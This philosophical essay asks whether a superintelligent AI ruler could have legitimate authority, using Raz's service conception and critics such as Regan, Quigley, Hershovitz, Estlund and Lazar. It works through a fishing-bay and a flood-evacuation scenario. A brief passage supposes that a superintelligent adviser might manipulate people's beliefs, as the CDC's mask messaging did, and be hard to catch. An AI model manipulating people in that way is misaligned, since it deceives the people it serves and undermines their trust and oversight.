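### Ten boats in a bay

The case for a ruler is stronger where people's actions interfere with one another's. Suppose ten boats fish the same bay. A boat that overfishes gains 3 but damages the stock, so every boat, including that one, loses 1. If all ten overfish, each has a net loss of 7.

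| Boats overfishing | Result for each that overfishes | Result for each that holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2 | −1 |
| 9 | −6 | −9 |
| 10 | −7 | – |

Whatever the others do, a skipper ends 2 better off by overfishing, because he gains 3 and bears only 1 of the damage he causes. If they all reason this way, they all end at −7 when they could all have been at 0.

Advice doesn't help here. If each of the ten skippers cared only about his own takings, a truthful adviser would have to tell all of them that overfishing pays. They would end at −7 even though they understood why.

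Now suppose the AI rules the bay and bans overfishing, and nine skippers obey. The tenth can obey and end at 0, or cheat and end at +2. If his only reasons are his own takings, he conforms to them less well by accepting the ban as binding, so under the normal justification thesis the ban has no authority over him. The thesis compares what happens if he accepts the directive with what happens if he doesn't, and the other nine hold back either way. It is therefore irrelevant that he would be at −7 if there were no ban. His own interest would favour obeying only if his cheating were likely to bring the whole scheme down.

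Raz never limited people's reasons to self-interest, so the tenth skipper may have other reasons. Suppose he has reason to count a loss to another skipper as some fraction *w* of the same loss to himself. If he cheats, he gains 2 and nine others lose 1 each, so he has more reason to obey if 9*w* is greater than 2, or *w* is more than about 0.22. He also has more reason to obey if he has a reason of fairness not to profit from the others' restraint and that reason outweighs a gain of 2. Under the thesis, the ruler's command can therefore bind the lone cheat, but only if the common good or fairness is already among his reasons.

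The ruler's command matters more for one of these reasons than for the other. Overfishing leaves the other nine skippers worse off by 9 in total, whether or not they are overfishing too. A skipper who gives enough weight to their losses should hold back even without a ban, so an adviser could have told him all he needed to know by showing him the table. The ban could still help him if he tended to persuade himself that the stock was healthier than it was. Fairness gives him a reason to hold back only when the others do. Before the ban, when everyone was overfishing, he was taking advantage of nobody. Once the other nine boats obey, he has a duty that he didn't have before, and good advice to him alone could not have produced it.

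The AI could also fine any boat that overfished. A fine of 3 would turn the cheat's +2 into −1, and he would stay within the limit out of prudence. But a protection racket could do the same, so the fine doesn't show that he has a duty to obey.

### A ruler people in fact obey

The results change if the AI issues the ban and the other nine skippers ignore it. A skipper who obeys while they overfish ends at −9, when he could have had −7 by joining them. Fairness doesn't require him to obey, because the others aren't making a sacrifice that he could exploit. So the ban binds him when the others obey it but may fail to bind him when they don't, even though the reasons behind it are equally good.

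Authority that rests on coordination depends on de facto authority. Raz thought that someone with legitimate authority would probably have de facto authority too, although Rocchè notes that he did not make it strictly necessary. Exceptions make sense where authority rests on other grounds. A hermit with perfect knowledge of mushrooms might pass Raz's test for a single villager who followed him. But a superintelligence cannot acquire authority based on coordination simply by being wiser. A hermit with a perfect plan for the fishery could do nothing with it, while a dull harbourmaster whom all ten skippers obeyed could keep them at 0. If the AI and the harbourmaster announced different fishing seasons, a skipper who kept to the AI's better one could easily do worse.

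General obedience isn't enough either. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, points out that a tyrant can coordinate people by threatening them and that a population can freely coordinate on evil ends, but neither regime has authority on Raz's test. He concludes that a state needs both knowledge and the power to coordinate. With only knowledge, it would be a theoretical authority, and with only the power to coordinate, it would be "a blunt coercive instrument". He also thinks that a state's coordination benefits everyone, whereas the value of its expertise varies from person to person. The ban in the bay does benefit everyone, including the tenth skipper, but he does better still by breaking it if he cares only about his own takings.

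An adviser can coordinate people when nobody gains by going their own way. If boats collide in the harbour mouth because no one knows which side to pass on, the AI can recommend the right-hand side. The recommendation will work as well as a law if every skipper expects the others to read it. The AI would then influence the skippers without claiming a right to command them.

However, an adviser can coordinate people only through their beliefs, and may be tempted to manipulate them. Quigley's example is the United States Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency told the public that masks were useful only for medical workers and for people who knew or strongly suspected that they were infected. It appears to have been worried about the supply for hospitals. The position made little sense, since medical workers were to wear masks whether or not they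 were infected, and outsiders noticed. By the time the agency reversed itself in April 2020, it had damaged its credibility. A body with the authority to ration masks could have said that they worked and that hospitals must have them first. A superintelligent adviser would face the same temptation more often and would be much harder to catch. This is perhaps the best argument for giving a wise machine some power to command, because it could then ask for sacrifices openly.

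New rulers don't always have to win obedience for themselves, since people may follow their orders out of obedience to an existing state. In September 2025, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister with responsibility for public procurement. It had begun as an assistant on the government's online services portal. Rama kept formal responsibility for setting it up and running it. A company bidding for a contract deals with the Albanian state, which it already obeys, so the software's decisions could have practical force without anyone deciding to obey software. If the delta's AI began issuing its orders on the town council's letterhead, most residents would probably comply for the same reason.

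People's attitudes to AI matter for this part of Raz's theory in a way they don't for the rest, but only some are relevant. People may believe that an AI would decide better than a minister and still disregard its decisions when those decisions go against them. The skippers need to know whether the others would keep to a limit they disliked, and they can't infer this from a general willingness to trust AI in government.

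### Regan: directives as evidence

When nine boats obey the ban, the tenth skipper may have a duty that he lacked before. One explanation is that he always had a reason not to exploit other people's restraint, and that this reason applies now that the others are holding back. If so, the AI did not create a reason for him. Donald Regan, an American legal scholar, thought that all authority worked this way, and set out the view in a long 1989 article on *The Morality of Freedom*. According to Kokešová's *Donald Regan vs. servisní koncepce autority* (2025), he accepted the theses of the service conception but denied that they show that an authority gives its subjects new reasons to act.

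On Regan's view, a directive may indicate reasons that people already have, and it may change the facts to which those reasons apply, such as how other people are likely to behave. A person who sees that a source is reliable can adopt what Regan called an indicative rule and do as the source directs, much as a sailor might make it a rule to stay in harbour when the barometer falls. The sailor's reason to stay in harbour is the storm, which the barometer only indicates.

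If Regan was right, the superintelligent ruler is an adviser that also has power. Its order to leave the delta gives the boatbuilder excellent evidence that he ought to go, and it changes his situation by emptying the town. But once he has taken both into account, the order gives him no further reason to leave. Step 4 of the argument, which infers a duty to obey from the AI's better judgement, would then fail for every ruler, however wise.

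Raz had a reply from 1986, when he rejected what he called the no-difference thesis. According to this thesis, authority can't change what people ought to do, since it should only tell them to do what they ought to do anyway. Raz thought it overlooked cases in which reasons leave several options open. The river is no reason to choose the first of October over the eighth as the last day for leaving, but the buses need a fixed date. Once the AI picks one, the residents must keep to it. Regan could say that the choice matters only because the buses and the neighbours will follow it, so this reply doesn't settle the dispute.

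Raz also replies that a directive has to bind people even when it is wrong, and mere evidence would not. Rocchè distinguishes this functional argument from one that appeals to experience. When a soldier disobeys a legitimate but bad order and turns out to have done the right thing, people feel inclined both to decorate him and to court-martial him. Raz thought exclusionary reasons explained this mixed reaction, because the order forbids the soldier to act on certain reasons but does not cancel them. But Moore replied that people have the same mixed feelings when two ordinary reasons conflict. Even if Raz's explanation were right, it would show only how people think about authority, and they could be mistaken. Raz's case therefore depends mostly on the functional argument.

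Suppose a resident's house stands on a spur of rock, and she has good but not conclusive evidence that the AI's order to leave should not have covered her. Nobody else would be affected if she stayed. On Regan's view, she should weigh the order as evidence against her own, and she may find that hers is stronger. On Raz's view, she should go, because the order is not clearly mistaken. With a superintelligence, the two views will nearly always give the same answer, since its word would be very strong evidence on almost any subject. They would differ in the rare case where she knew something that the AI had not taken into account.

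In *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of "Obey"* (1990), Regan wrote that his position and Raz's look very similar from a perspective that takes in the whole of political philosophy, though the two disagreed about many things. When Raz revised his account in 2006, he named eleven people whose comments had helped him, Regan among them, and predicted that most would find his answers insufficient. Gur reports that legal philosophers increasingly share doubts like Regan's, holding that law can indicate or trigger reasons but can't constitute new ones. Gur himself takes a middle position, arguing that the fact that a law requires something can be a reason to do it, but only because of underlying values that law can serve under certain conditions.

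Kokešová tries to turn Regan's theory against itself, using distinctions from the philosopher David Enoch. A pedestrian who steps into the road triggers the driver's existing reason not to kill people, and the driver brakes. A doctor who tells a patient about an illness makes him aware of a reason that the illness has already triggered. But a manager who orders an employee to draft a document triggers her existing reason to follow instructions and also gives her a new reason, to follow this instruction by drafting the document. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving, and he counts requests and promises as examples too.

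Kokešová extends Enoch's list of ways a person can give herself a new reason to include making a decision and adopting one of Regan's indicative rules. She concludes that Regan's theory needs new reasons after all. This seems right about people who have adopted such a rule. But the boatbuilder believes the forecast and has never resolved to do whatever the AI tells him, so if the new reason depends on adopting the rule, he doesn't have it. A person could also adopt a rule of following an adviser, so the argument gives the ruler no advantage.

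On Enoch's account, to give someone a reason robustly, a speaker must intend to give it, communicate that intention, and intend the listener's reason to depend on recognising it. Only persons can do this, because only they form a will of their own. A rain cloud can give someone a reason to take an umbrella without asking him to. If a superintelligent ruler had no such intentions, its orders would be more like the cloud than like the manager. People would have excellent grounds to follow the orders, but nobody would have commanded them to. High intelligence alone doesn't settle whether an AI could have such intentions.

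### Habits of obedience

Quigley accepts Raz's point that nobody could deliberate about every law or piece of advice, but thinks that exclusionary reasons are the wrong way to meet it. His objection starts from how coarse laws are. For example, a government might reasonably divide the country into districts during a pandemic and forbid travel between them. A woman lives on one side of a boundary, and somebody she loves is ill a few streets away on the other side, without proper care. She is not an epidemiologist and does better on public health by deferring to the government, so the order seems to exclude her own judgement about it. Yet it is hard to believe that the officials who drew the line knew better than she does whether she should cross it. She has what Quigley calls accidental expertise, which is special information that bears on how the law applies in one case.

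Raz allowed that people might reject a directive when its mistake was clear, as with the sum that can't be right. Quigley replies that in most of the important cases the mistake is neither clear nor undetectable. He calls these cases suspicious because something about them would make a sensible person stop and think. The pandemic order becomes suspicious if the trip is long, with fuel stops and a night in a hotel, because the risks to others are then harder to judge. Neither automatic obedience nor instinctive defiance looks right in such cases. People who worry that they are biased in their own favour could disobey only when they are, say, more than 75 per cent confident that the order is mistaken, rather than 51 per cent.

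Quigley proposes a habit of obedience instead, by which he means a trained and automatic disposition that unusual circumstances can interrupt. A commuter doesn't think about her route to work until she hears that the road is closed, and then she considers every relevant reason. Quigley applies Raz's own standard, under which a habit is justified if relying on it is generally the best way for a person to conform to the reasons that apply to her. He argues that the habit of obeying reasonably just laws meets this standard better than a policy of exclusion does.

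In one of his examples, a man makes it a rule not to consider going home early from work, because thinking about it every day would be a nuisance. Over lunch, he discusses the rule with a colleague, uses today as an illustration and notices that today is an ideal day to leave early. If his rule excluded the reasons for leaving early, he would have to stay, although he has already done the thinking that the rule was meant to save him. If he only had a habit of not considering the question, he could go home.

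A defender of Raz might answer that people who are free to reconsider an order whenever something seems odd will do so often, especially when they dislike the order. Quigley thinks that general habits, the convenience of following the law and the fear of punishment will keep institutions stable enough. That is plausible for driving on the right, but less so for the ten boats, where each skipper always has an incentive to find the circumstances unusual. Quigley leaves open whether what remains of Raz's theory is a modest account of authority or a form of scepticism about it.

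Many of the reasons human laws are coarse would not apply to a superintelligent ruler. Quigley thinks that a law that attended to every circumstance would be too cumbersome to use, but an AI could give each resident a separate order, with an exemption for the woman whose relative is ill across the boundary. She would then seldom know anything relevant that the AI had missed. Individual orders would make coordination harder, though. Any skipper can see whether the others are keeping a ban that covers all ten boats, but if each has a private quota, calculated in ways he can't follow, he has to take the ruler's word that the others are making a comparable sacrifice.

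Quigley also warns that obedience can become so habitual that people stop noticing when they should interrupt it, and he recommends guarding against too much habit as well as too little. Under a ruler that almost never erred, too much habit would be the more likely danger. The residents could form the same habit with an adviser, following each recommendation because the last thousand were good. After thirty years, having a ruler rather than an adviser might make little practical difference, except that only a ruler could accuse the boatbuilder of disobedience.

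## 2003 onwards: whether wisdom can replace citizens' equal say

The people of the delta never voted on whether to leave, and Raz's test did not require a vote. Many people would still think that a town has a right to decide such a question for itself, even if it decides badly. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Scott Hershovitz used that conviction to argue that the normal justification thesis, step 1 of the case for obeying the machine, is the wrong test for governments.

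### Good decisions and fair procedures

Hershovitz distinguished substantive theories, on which a ruler's legitimacy depends on the content of its directives, from procedural theories, on which it depends on how the ruler arrived at them. Raz's theory is substantive. That suits a doctor's authority, because a patient doesn't care whether her doctor read the research herself or rang a colleague, as long as the treatment is right. But citizens do care how their government decides. They object when ministers settle important matters in secret, even if the decisions are good, because secrecy keeps citizens out of a debate about their own lives.

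Hershovitz concluded that a government that passes the test may still lack legitimacy because it gave its citizens no say, while one that fails it may be legitimate because its laws came out of a fair vote. On the second point, he wrote that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right," and drew on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argued that when people disagree but need a common decision, a law they enact democratically deserves respect whatever its merits.

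Hershovitz also thought that Raz began from a misleading picture, in which one group rules and another obeys. A football team that votes on which tournament to enter binds its own members, and a country might do the same. He did not base this on consent, because he agreed with Raz that consenting to a wicked government creates no duty to obey it. He admitted that people who are outvoted are a problem for his view, because it is unclear in what sense they have bound themselves.

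Not all his reasons for giving people a say apply to a superintelligence. One was that nobody has a better claim to make everyone's moral decisions because nobody is generally better placed to discover moral truth, but a superintelligent ruler is better placed by definition. His other reasons apply better. People run their own lives partly by shaping the laws they live under, and they lose that part of their freedom if they merely receive good decisions. Justice may require a fair distribution of power as well as money, and a superintelligent ruler would have nearly all the power. People without a say may also become resigned and stop trying to affect anything, however good the decisions are.

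Hershovitz accepted, however, that a fair procedure that kept producing disasters could undermine the very values that recommended it, and that democracy may sometimes lead to decisions too bad to justify keeping it. When the alternative is another human government, letting everyone take part usually makes decisions only modestly worse. Compared with a ruler that is right nearly every time, even a competent democracy's decisions would look much worse, and the gap would grow as the machine improved. A democrat who opposes rule by the machine therefore has to say how many worse decisions they would accept to keep an equal say.

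### Raz's defence of democracy

Raz defended democracy mainly as a means. In *Ethics in the Public Domain* (1994), he described it as a system that lets people take an informed part in politics in order to produce sound decisions, and he thought its legitimacy depended on producing them. He granted that participation is valuable in itself, which might justify accepting somewhat worse results. But he did not think that counting votes was enough to justify democracy. An electoral system counts a vote against capital punishment because someone cast it, whether or not capital punishment is wrong. Raz asked why voters should struggle to form a correct opinion if opinions were all that mattered.

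Rondel's *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (2012) argues that this defence makes democracy easy to replace. If an anonymous opinion poll reached sound decisions as often as elections did, it would have as much authority. Citizens could also abolish their democracy as soon as more competent rulers became available, and a superintelligence would be far more competent.

The instrumental case for democracy often relies on the number of voters. Aristotle thought that many ordinary people might together judge better than a few good ones, and the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out when this would be true. If 1,001 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, each with a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74 per cent of the time. With 10,001 voters, it will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each of the 10,001 has only a 49 per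 cent chance of being right, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. Rondel doubts that we can generally assume voters do better than chance. He cites David Estlund's observation that people with systematically racist or sexist views could easily do worse. Even on favourable assumptions, the calculation is a reason to prefer a crowd to a few human experts, but not to a machine that judges better than the whole crowd.

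Rondel holds that democratic authority comes partly from the fairness of the procedure. He considers a citizen who always votes for the party she thinks will govern best and has never voted for a winner. She must believe that the electorate has chosen wrongly every time, yet she can reasonably regard each government as entitled to make law, and its reliability can't be her reason. But Rondel does not think fairness is enough. Drawing one ballot at random and following it would be as fair as majority rule, but it would be absurd.

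### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that someone should rule because they know best. A dinner guest may know more about nutrition than her hosts, but that does not entitle her to plan the family's meals, even if they agree that her advice is right.

The distinction between experts and bosses defeats the bare claim that the wise should rule, because that claim infers a right to rule from wisdom alone. It does not refute the service conception, because Raz's argument also relies on the normal justification thesis. Anyone who uses the distinction against Raz is only denying step 1, and needs a reason for denying it.

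Estlund held that nobody may exercise coercive political power over people without a justification that every qualified point of view could accept, where "qualified" means roughly "reasonable". Reasonable people disagree about who the political experts are, so claims to expertise can't supply this justification. In the delta, reasonable people might all accept that the AI is an expert on floods and still disagree about whether it is an expert on what a working harbour is worth. But if its moral record ever became so good that only unreasonable people doubted it, the requirement would protect citizens much less.

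Thomas Mulligan objects in *Social Theory and Practice* that Estlund's requirement would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government, because reasonable people can object to those too. A democrat could answer by narrowing what counts as a reasonable objection, but would then have to explain why an objection to rule by a machine is reasonable when an objection to majority rule is not.

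Estlund thought that people can sometimes be under an authority they have not agreed to. In one of his examples, a flight attendant takes charge after a crash and orders an able passenger to help the injured. The passenger must obey even if he refuses to accept her authority, because refusing would be wrong. The boatbuilder might be in the same position on the night of a flood, but it is much harder to see whom he would wrong by refusing to give the AI authority over his whole life.

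### Equality under a machine

Thomas Christiano, in *The Authority of Democracy* (2004), based democratic authority directly on equality. People have an interest in being treated as equals and in being able to see that they are. Everyone is fallible and tends to favour their own interests, so if a few people decide for everybody, the rest have good reason to suspect that they count for less. An equal vote lets everyone see that they are treated as equals. A citizen who disobeys a democratic law puts his own judgement above everyone else's and so treats them as inferiors. A majority loses this authority if, for instance, it takes the vote away from a minority.

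Daniel Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), compared citizens with friends. If two friends always did what the richer one wanted, they would not be living as equals, even if the arrangement suited them both. Citizens need common rules, and they can settle on them by obeying the result of a fair vote, without letting anyone's greater power decide.

Both arguments explain why a democratic law might bind someone who is sure that he knows better. They count less clearly against rule by a machine, because both are mainly about inequality between people. When the AI governs the delta, no resident, from the mayor to the boatbuilder, has any say, so none ranks above another. If the AI has no interests of its own, it also lacks the bias that made Christiano distrust rule by a few.

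One answer is that some people would still rank above the rest, namely whoever built, owns or can adjust the AI. That is a serious objection to any AI that a company or a ministry is likely to run. A defender of the four steps could avoid it by supposing that nobody controls the AI. The residents would then be equal to one another but all subject to the AI. People don't feel inferior to the tide, which can also make them move house, but the tide doesn't give orders or expect obedience. An AI that does both seems to be in a social relationship with the residents, with them in the lower position. Arguments about equality among citizens don't settle whether that is objectionable in the same way as being ruled by a neighbour.

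### Authorities that express a community

Some people value their government for being theirs, whether or not it treats them as equals. Cyr (2015), in *Functional and Existential Authorities*, argues that Raz's theory leaves this out. He calls an authority functional if people accept it for the service it provides, and existential if they accept it because it embodies a community they belong to. He takes the distinction partly from Max Weber, who contrasted acting to get results with acting on a value held for its own sake, such as honour or religious duty. Weber also thought that under a modern legal order people obey as members of an organisation.

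Cyr finds the difficulty in Raz's example of the general, whose orders bind soldiers because they already have reason to defend their country. Raz did not explain why they have that reason, and Cyr points out that treating each soldier's own life as the ultimate value could not explain it. The general's authority seems to depend on a prior attachment to the country.

However, Cyr mainly describes how people understand authority. If citizens see a government as an expression of who they are, that explains why they accept it, but does not show that they are right to. Raz could also count loyalty among the soldiers' reasons, if loyalty is a good reason. And an authority can express a community without giving its members a vote. Many peoples have identified with a king, and if children on the delta grew up with the AI, sang songs about it and thanked it every spring for their lives, they might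 come to identify with it too. Cyr's distinction gives the boatbuilder a reason to resist a machine that a contractor installed last year, but it would give his grandchildren a much weaker one.

### What a people achieves for itself

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), a paper about who should choose the values of AI systems, divides the reasons against rule by experts into two groups. The instrumental reasons are that experts might fail to serve the public or might make inequality worse. The non-instrumental reasons are that imposing values on people or dominating them would be wrong even if the results were good. According to the paper, advocates of democratic approaches often don't make clear which kind they mean. This difference matters here because the four steps assume a ruler that serves people well, which sets aside most of the instrumental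 reasons.

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, the rule of those most likely to decide correctly, do not apply when the ruler is an AI. He defines this AI as more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively, which rules out the reply that a crowd of voters can be wiser than the experts. Two other familiar objections also lose their force. Critics of human epistocracy warn that well-informed voters come disproportionately from privileged groups and may share those groups' blind spots. An AI could pick up the same blind spots from its training data, but it would not meet the definition if they made its decisions worse than people's. The worry that experts will serve their own interests is a reason not to choose a selfish AI, and the argument assumes that people have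 not chosen one.

Donahue uses this result to argue that if something is still wrong with epistocracy after an AI removes its usual defects, the fault lies in epistocracy itself. In his view, something is still wrong because no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to the individuals in it, adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. He calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection and offers it as a new reason to value democracy, and as a guide to using digital technology in politics however good the technology becomes at identifying correct decisions.

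Suppose two countries abolish the death penalty. In one, campaigners spend forty years changing their neighbours' minds until parliament votes for abolition. In the other, an AI orders it on its first day in charge. Both countries now have the same law, but only in the first did the people abolish the death penalty together. That is true even if citizens of the second are kind and brave in private life and agree with the order.

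The achievement in this example also meant that prisoners were executed during those forty years, and they had little reason to value their country's moral record above their lives. Donahue's objection is therefore more persuasive when the people making a decision are the ones who would suffer if it were bad. If the delta's residents voted to stay, the adults would be risking the lives of children who had no vote as well as their own.

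### Ruling without giving orders

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, holds that anyone who governs others must answer for what they use their power for, how they use it, and who gave them the right to it. Making good decisions addresses only the first question. He bases the other two on liberty, equality between people and collective self-determination, which is a community's power to shape the terms on which it lives. His example is the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures are impeccable, but Lazar concludes that it lacks authority to govern because it exists by the company's decision. In his view, that authority has to come from the community through democratic procedures, although a grave emergency might justify power without it.

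He also asks whether a government needs to give orders at all. In his thought experiment Pre-Emptopolis, people spend most of their lives in an online world where software makes forbidden acts impossible. Nobody can assault anyone or steal, and messages that break the rules do not arrive. Since no one can disobey, a duty to obey would have no use, but it still matters who gave the designers the right to choose the rules. Lazar infers that the duty that goes with a right to govern is a duty not to resist the government. Raz's test does not obviously apply where there are no directives to follow. If the AI cut off the delta's water instead of ordering people out, the boatbuilder would have no order to assess, but he could still ask what gave the AI the right to do this.

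Lazar thinks that a government's subjects should be able to influence its rules, understand them, rely on their consistent application, hold those who apply them to account, and resist as a last resort. (Whether a ruler must answer to the people it commands is a separate dispute, which Darwall's work opened in 2006.) Laws make some of this possible almost as a side effect. A state that relies on people to follow its laws voluntarily has to publish them, and people who can read a law can also break it in public as a protest. A government that works through software doesn't need to publish its rules or rely on people to follow them voluntarily.

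According to Lazar, companies already govern in this way through chatbots, and so do the chatbots. Anthropic's first "constitution" for its Claude models combined principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with Apple's terms of service without ranking them, which left most of the interpreting to the model.

Lazar's requirement of democratic authorisation does not by itself exclude a superintelligent ruler, because a town could vote for one. The AI would then be both wise and authorised, and the remaining question is whether the town could withdraw its authorisation.

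### Whether the town could change its mind

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, think that in practice a machine could not replace citizens' equal say. They discuss Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer called Multivac interviews a single voter and then decides who will run the country, and ask why a machine that captured people's wishes accurately shouldn't replace elections. Part of their answer is that everyone can see how an election works and that each vote counts once, whereas nobody can follow how a language model combines millions of opinions, so people can't give informed consent to it.

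Their further argument applies even to a ruler whose workings people trusted. They say legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation within a community of relative equals. If people believed their ruler was superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgement, so the authorisation would become unconditional and deference blind. Citizens would also lose a basis of their self-respect, the understanding that they can make valid claims on their own account.

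People can dismiss an expert without being qualified to judge the expert's decisions. A patient can change doctors without being able to fault the prescription, and a constitution like the one Rost imagines would let voters dismiss the AI by not renewing its mandate. But if the only good reason to change rulers is that another would decide better, voting the AI out would always be a mistake, and everyone would know it. Voters would have a reason to do it only if having a say mattered apart from the results. The argument about blind deference therefore depends on that claim, which Hershovitz defended. Revel and Pénigaud also predict that people will in fact give up their independence, which is plausible but uncertain, since people often ignore experts whose superiority they admit. They recommend using AI to summarise what a public thinks, so that people can reflect on it, and never letting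 the summary bind anyone.

### Equal standing as one of the subject's reasons

The best reply for the service conception is that it already covers all of this. Residents have a reason to live together as equals, and if that reason is strong, a good ruler must take it into account like any other. In his 2006 revision of the theory, Raz said that if people do have a duty to obey whoever a majority elects, that only shows that elected rulers meet his conditions. He added that some democratic governments may have limited authority because they express people's standing as free and autonomous agents. Rondel concedes that this makes the theory look less instrumental than most readers have supposed, but he thinks Raz's lack of enthusiasm for democracy elsewhere shows that Raz still judges authority by its results.

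Hershovitz had already rejected a reply of this kind. He argued that if every sound consideration about legitimacy counts as one of the subject's reasons, the normal justification thesis will agree with whatever theory is true and will no longer compete with any of them. He also thought that the thesis tests a directive only on the matter it covers. On this reading, a rule about prescription drugs is legitimate if it helps people make better decisions about drugs, and whether they made those decisions in the right way is a separate question.

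The charge of emptiness is too strong, because even the broad form of the thesis excludes a ruler who appeals only to his birth or his own interests. A problem that seems more serious is that Raz's reply explains why an outvoted citizen should obey a democracy, but not why anyone may refuse a wise ruler whom nobody chose. A citizen who obeys a law he voted against does better at treating his neighbours as equals than he would by overriding them, so even a poor law can bind him. But if the AI already rules the delta without a vote and everybody else obeys it, no one gains a say when the boatbuilder disobeys. His neighbours are no more equal, and the town has achieved nothing as a people. An equal say has real value, but he cannot realise it alone, so it barely affects the comparison between his obeying and his judging for himself.

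A defender of the service conception could count equal standing as a reason against accepting an authority, since Raz allowed that such reasons might defeat the case for it. That would protect the boatbuilder, but it would also concede Hershovitz's point that better results are not enough to justify authority.

The dependence thesis offers the residents more, because it requires a ruler to base its directives on their reasons. A superintelligence that understood how much they valued deciding together would not usually decide for them. It might order an evacuation when the river was rising, but otherwise explain the risks, set out the choice between stronger flood walls and higher ground, and direct the town to hold a vote. It would then rule much less than it could. But the town would have its vote only because the AI judged that voting mattered enough, just as Facebook's users have the Oversight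 Board only because Facebook created it, and the AI could withdraw the vote if its judgement changed.

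## 2006 onwards: matters people should decide for themselves

Most people expect to decide for themselves whom to marry and what work to do. Raz's 1986 theory gave such choices only weak protection. If a ruler picked spouses better than people do, its choice would seem to bind them unless there was a strong enough reason to reject its authority. In 2006, Raz added a condition to address such cases.

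### Authority person by person

Raz's test gives a government authority over some people and not others, as with the bridge engineer who knows more about bridges than the ministry. His own example, in *The Morality of Freedom*, was drug safety, where the government's rules may bind the general public but not an expert pharmacologist, who would do better relying on her own knowledge. He also mentioned someone who has spent his life in a village by a river, as the boatbuilder may well have, and who may not be under the government's authority on how to navigate and conserve that river.

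An expert outside the law's authority may still have reason to comply with it. Raz accepted that disobedience can weaken a just government, but denied that every breach does. Expertise also makes no difference where a law works by coordinating people. If all hospitals must record morphine doses in the same format, a pharmacologist gains nothing by using a better one on her own.

Superintelligence would remove most of this variation. Suppose that an ordinary patient judges a drug's safety correctly 60% of the time, the regulator 90% and the pharmacologist 95%, and that all their mistakes are equally serious. The regulator then has authority over the patient but not over the pharmacologist. An AI that was right 99.9% of the time would have authority over the patient, the pharmacologist and the regulator's own staff. A smaller lead would also be enough, because the normal justification thesis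 requires only that people do better by following the ruler, by any margin.

Differences in how people respond to orders would matter less too. A forgetful patient may do better on a fixed dose than on an ideal dose that changes every day, so daily orders that bind her neighbour might not bind her. But a ruler that understood her would notice this and order the fixed dose. Human governments lack authority over many people because those people know better, but almost nobody would know better than a superintelligent ruler. Any remaining limit on its authority would have to come from something other than knowledge.

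### The independence condition

In his 2006 article, Raz made a ruler's legitimacy depend on the independence condition as well as the normal justification thesis. Even where people would conform better to their reasons by following the ruler, it has authority only on matters where conforming to reason is more important than deciding for oneself without an authority's help.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alf, whose government employs psychologists. Their directives would lead him to better friendships than he would form on his own, but it would still be better for him to act on his own imperfect idea of friendship. Similarly, a son might choose a worse present for his mother than a friend with excellent taste would, but it may matter more that he chooses it himself. The encyclopedia suggests, more tentatively, that the condition might also cover a financial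 adviser's instructions about how a client should arrange her life.

Raz could not have replaced the extra condition by counting Alf's reason to choose his own friends among the reasons that a good ruler should serve, because an order to befriend someone cannot help Alf act on a reason to choose without orders. The ruler can respect that reason only by leaving the decision to him. Raz thought that the ability to act on one's own judgement is valuable mainly because it helps people conform to reason, so on most matters they lose little by relying on someone who judges better. On matters like friendship, however, deciding for oneself has a value that doesn't depend on getting the answer right.

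Where the independence condition fails, even a correct directive isn't binding. Alf may still take it as advice. If the AI ordered him to befriend the postman, he could think it over, visit the postman and find that he liked him. If he never visited, he would have disobeyed the AI but wouldn't have breached a duty.

Raz said very little about which matters the condition covers, and he gave no list of them or method for drawing one up. Tucker (2012), in *The Limits of Razian Authority*, defends him against the charge that his theory sets no substantive limits on what a ruler may command, but says Raz set them "reluctantly and equivocally". *Raz's "Service Conception" of Authority*, a book chapter on how the two conditions fit together, concludes that his account raises but does not answer the question of where legitimate political authority ends.

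The powers a superintelligent ruler could have depend partly on how we read the condition. It might put some kinds of decision, such as the choice of a spouse, beyond the authority of any ruler, however wise. Or it might require a person to weigh what she would gain by following the ruler against what she would lose by not deciding for herself.

Suppose a woman's own choice of spouse would fall 20 points short of the best choice she could make, and choosing for herself is worth 30 points. Even a ruler that never erred could gain her only 20, so it would have no authority over her marriage. Suppose also that her investments fall 10 points short and managing them herself is worth 3. A bank that could recover 2 of the 10 points would have no authority over her investments, but an AI that could recover 9 would. If the condition requires weighing the gain from obeying against the value of deciding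 for oneself, a wiser ruler has authority over more matters, but never over those where people's own choices fall short by less than deciding for themselves is worth.

Good advice lowers that limit. If the AI could recover 8 of the 10 points by advising her, ordering her would add only 1 more point. She gains 3 by deciding for herself, so the decision stays with her. These figures are only illustrative, and Raz doubted that values like these share a common scale. But if weighing them is the right approach, an AI that advises well has less authority to give orders.

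### Being the author of a life

Raz had explained why deciding for oneself matters in *The Morality of Freedom*, where he described an autonomous person as partly the author of his own life. Wolff thought authority violated a different kind of autonomy, taking responsibility for every moral decision. A person can be the author of his life while following many rules that other people made.

*The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) sets out the three things Raz thought autonomy requires: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options and independence. By independence he meant freedom from coercion and manipulation. This differs from the independence condition he later placed on authority.

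To explain what an adequate range is, Raz imagined a man who falls into a pit and can't climb out or call for help. He has enough food to live on and can choose whether to eat now or later, and whether to scratch his left ear. Raz also imagined a woman alone on a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her. Any choice she makes could get her killed, so she can think only of escaping. Raz thought neither was autonomous, because the man has only trivial choices and the woman only desperate ones. People need both important and minor choices, varied enough to make different kinds of life possible.

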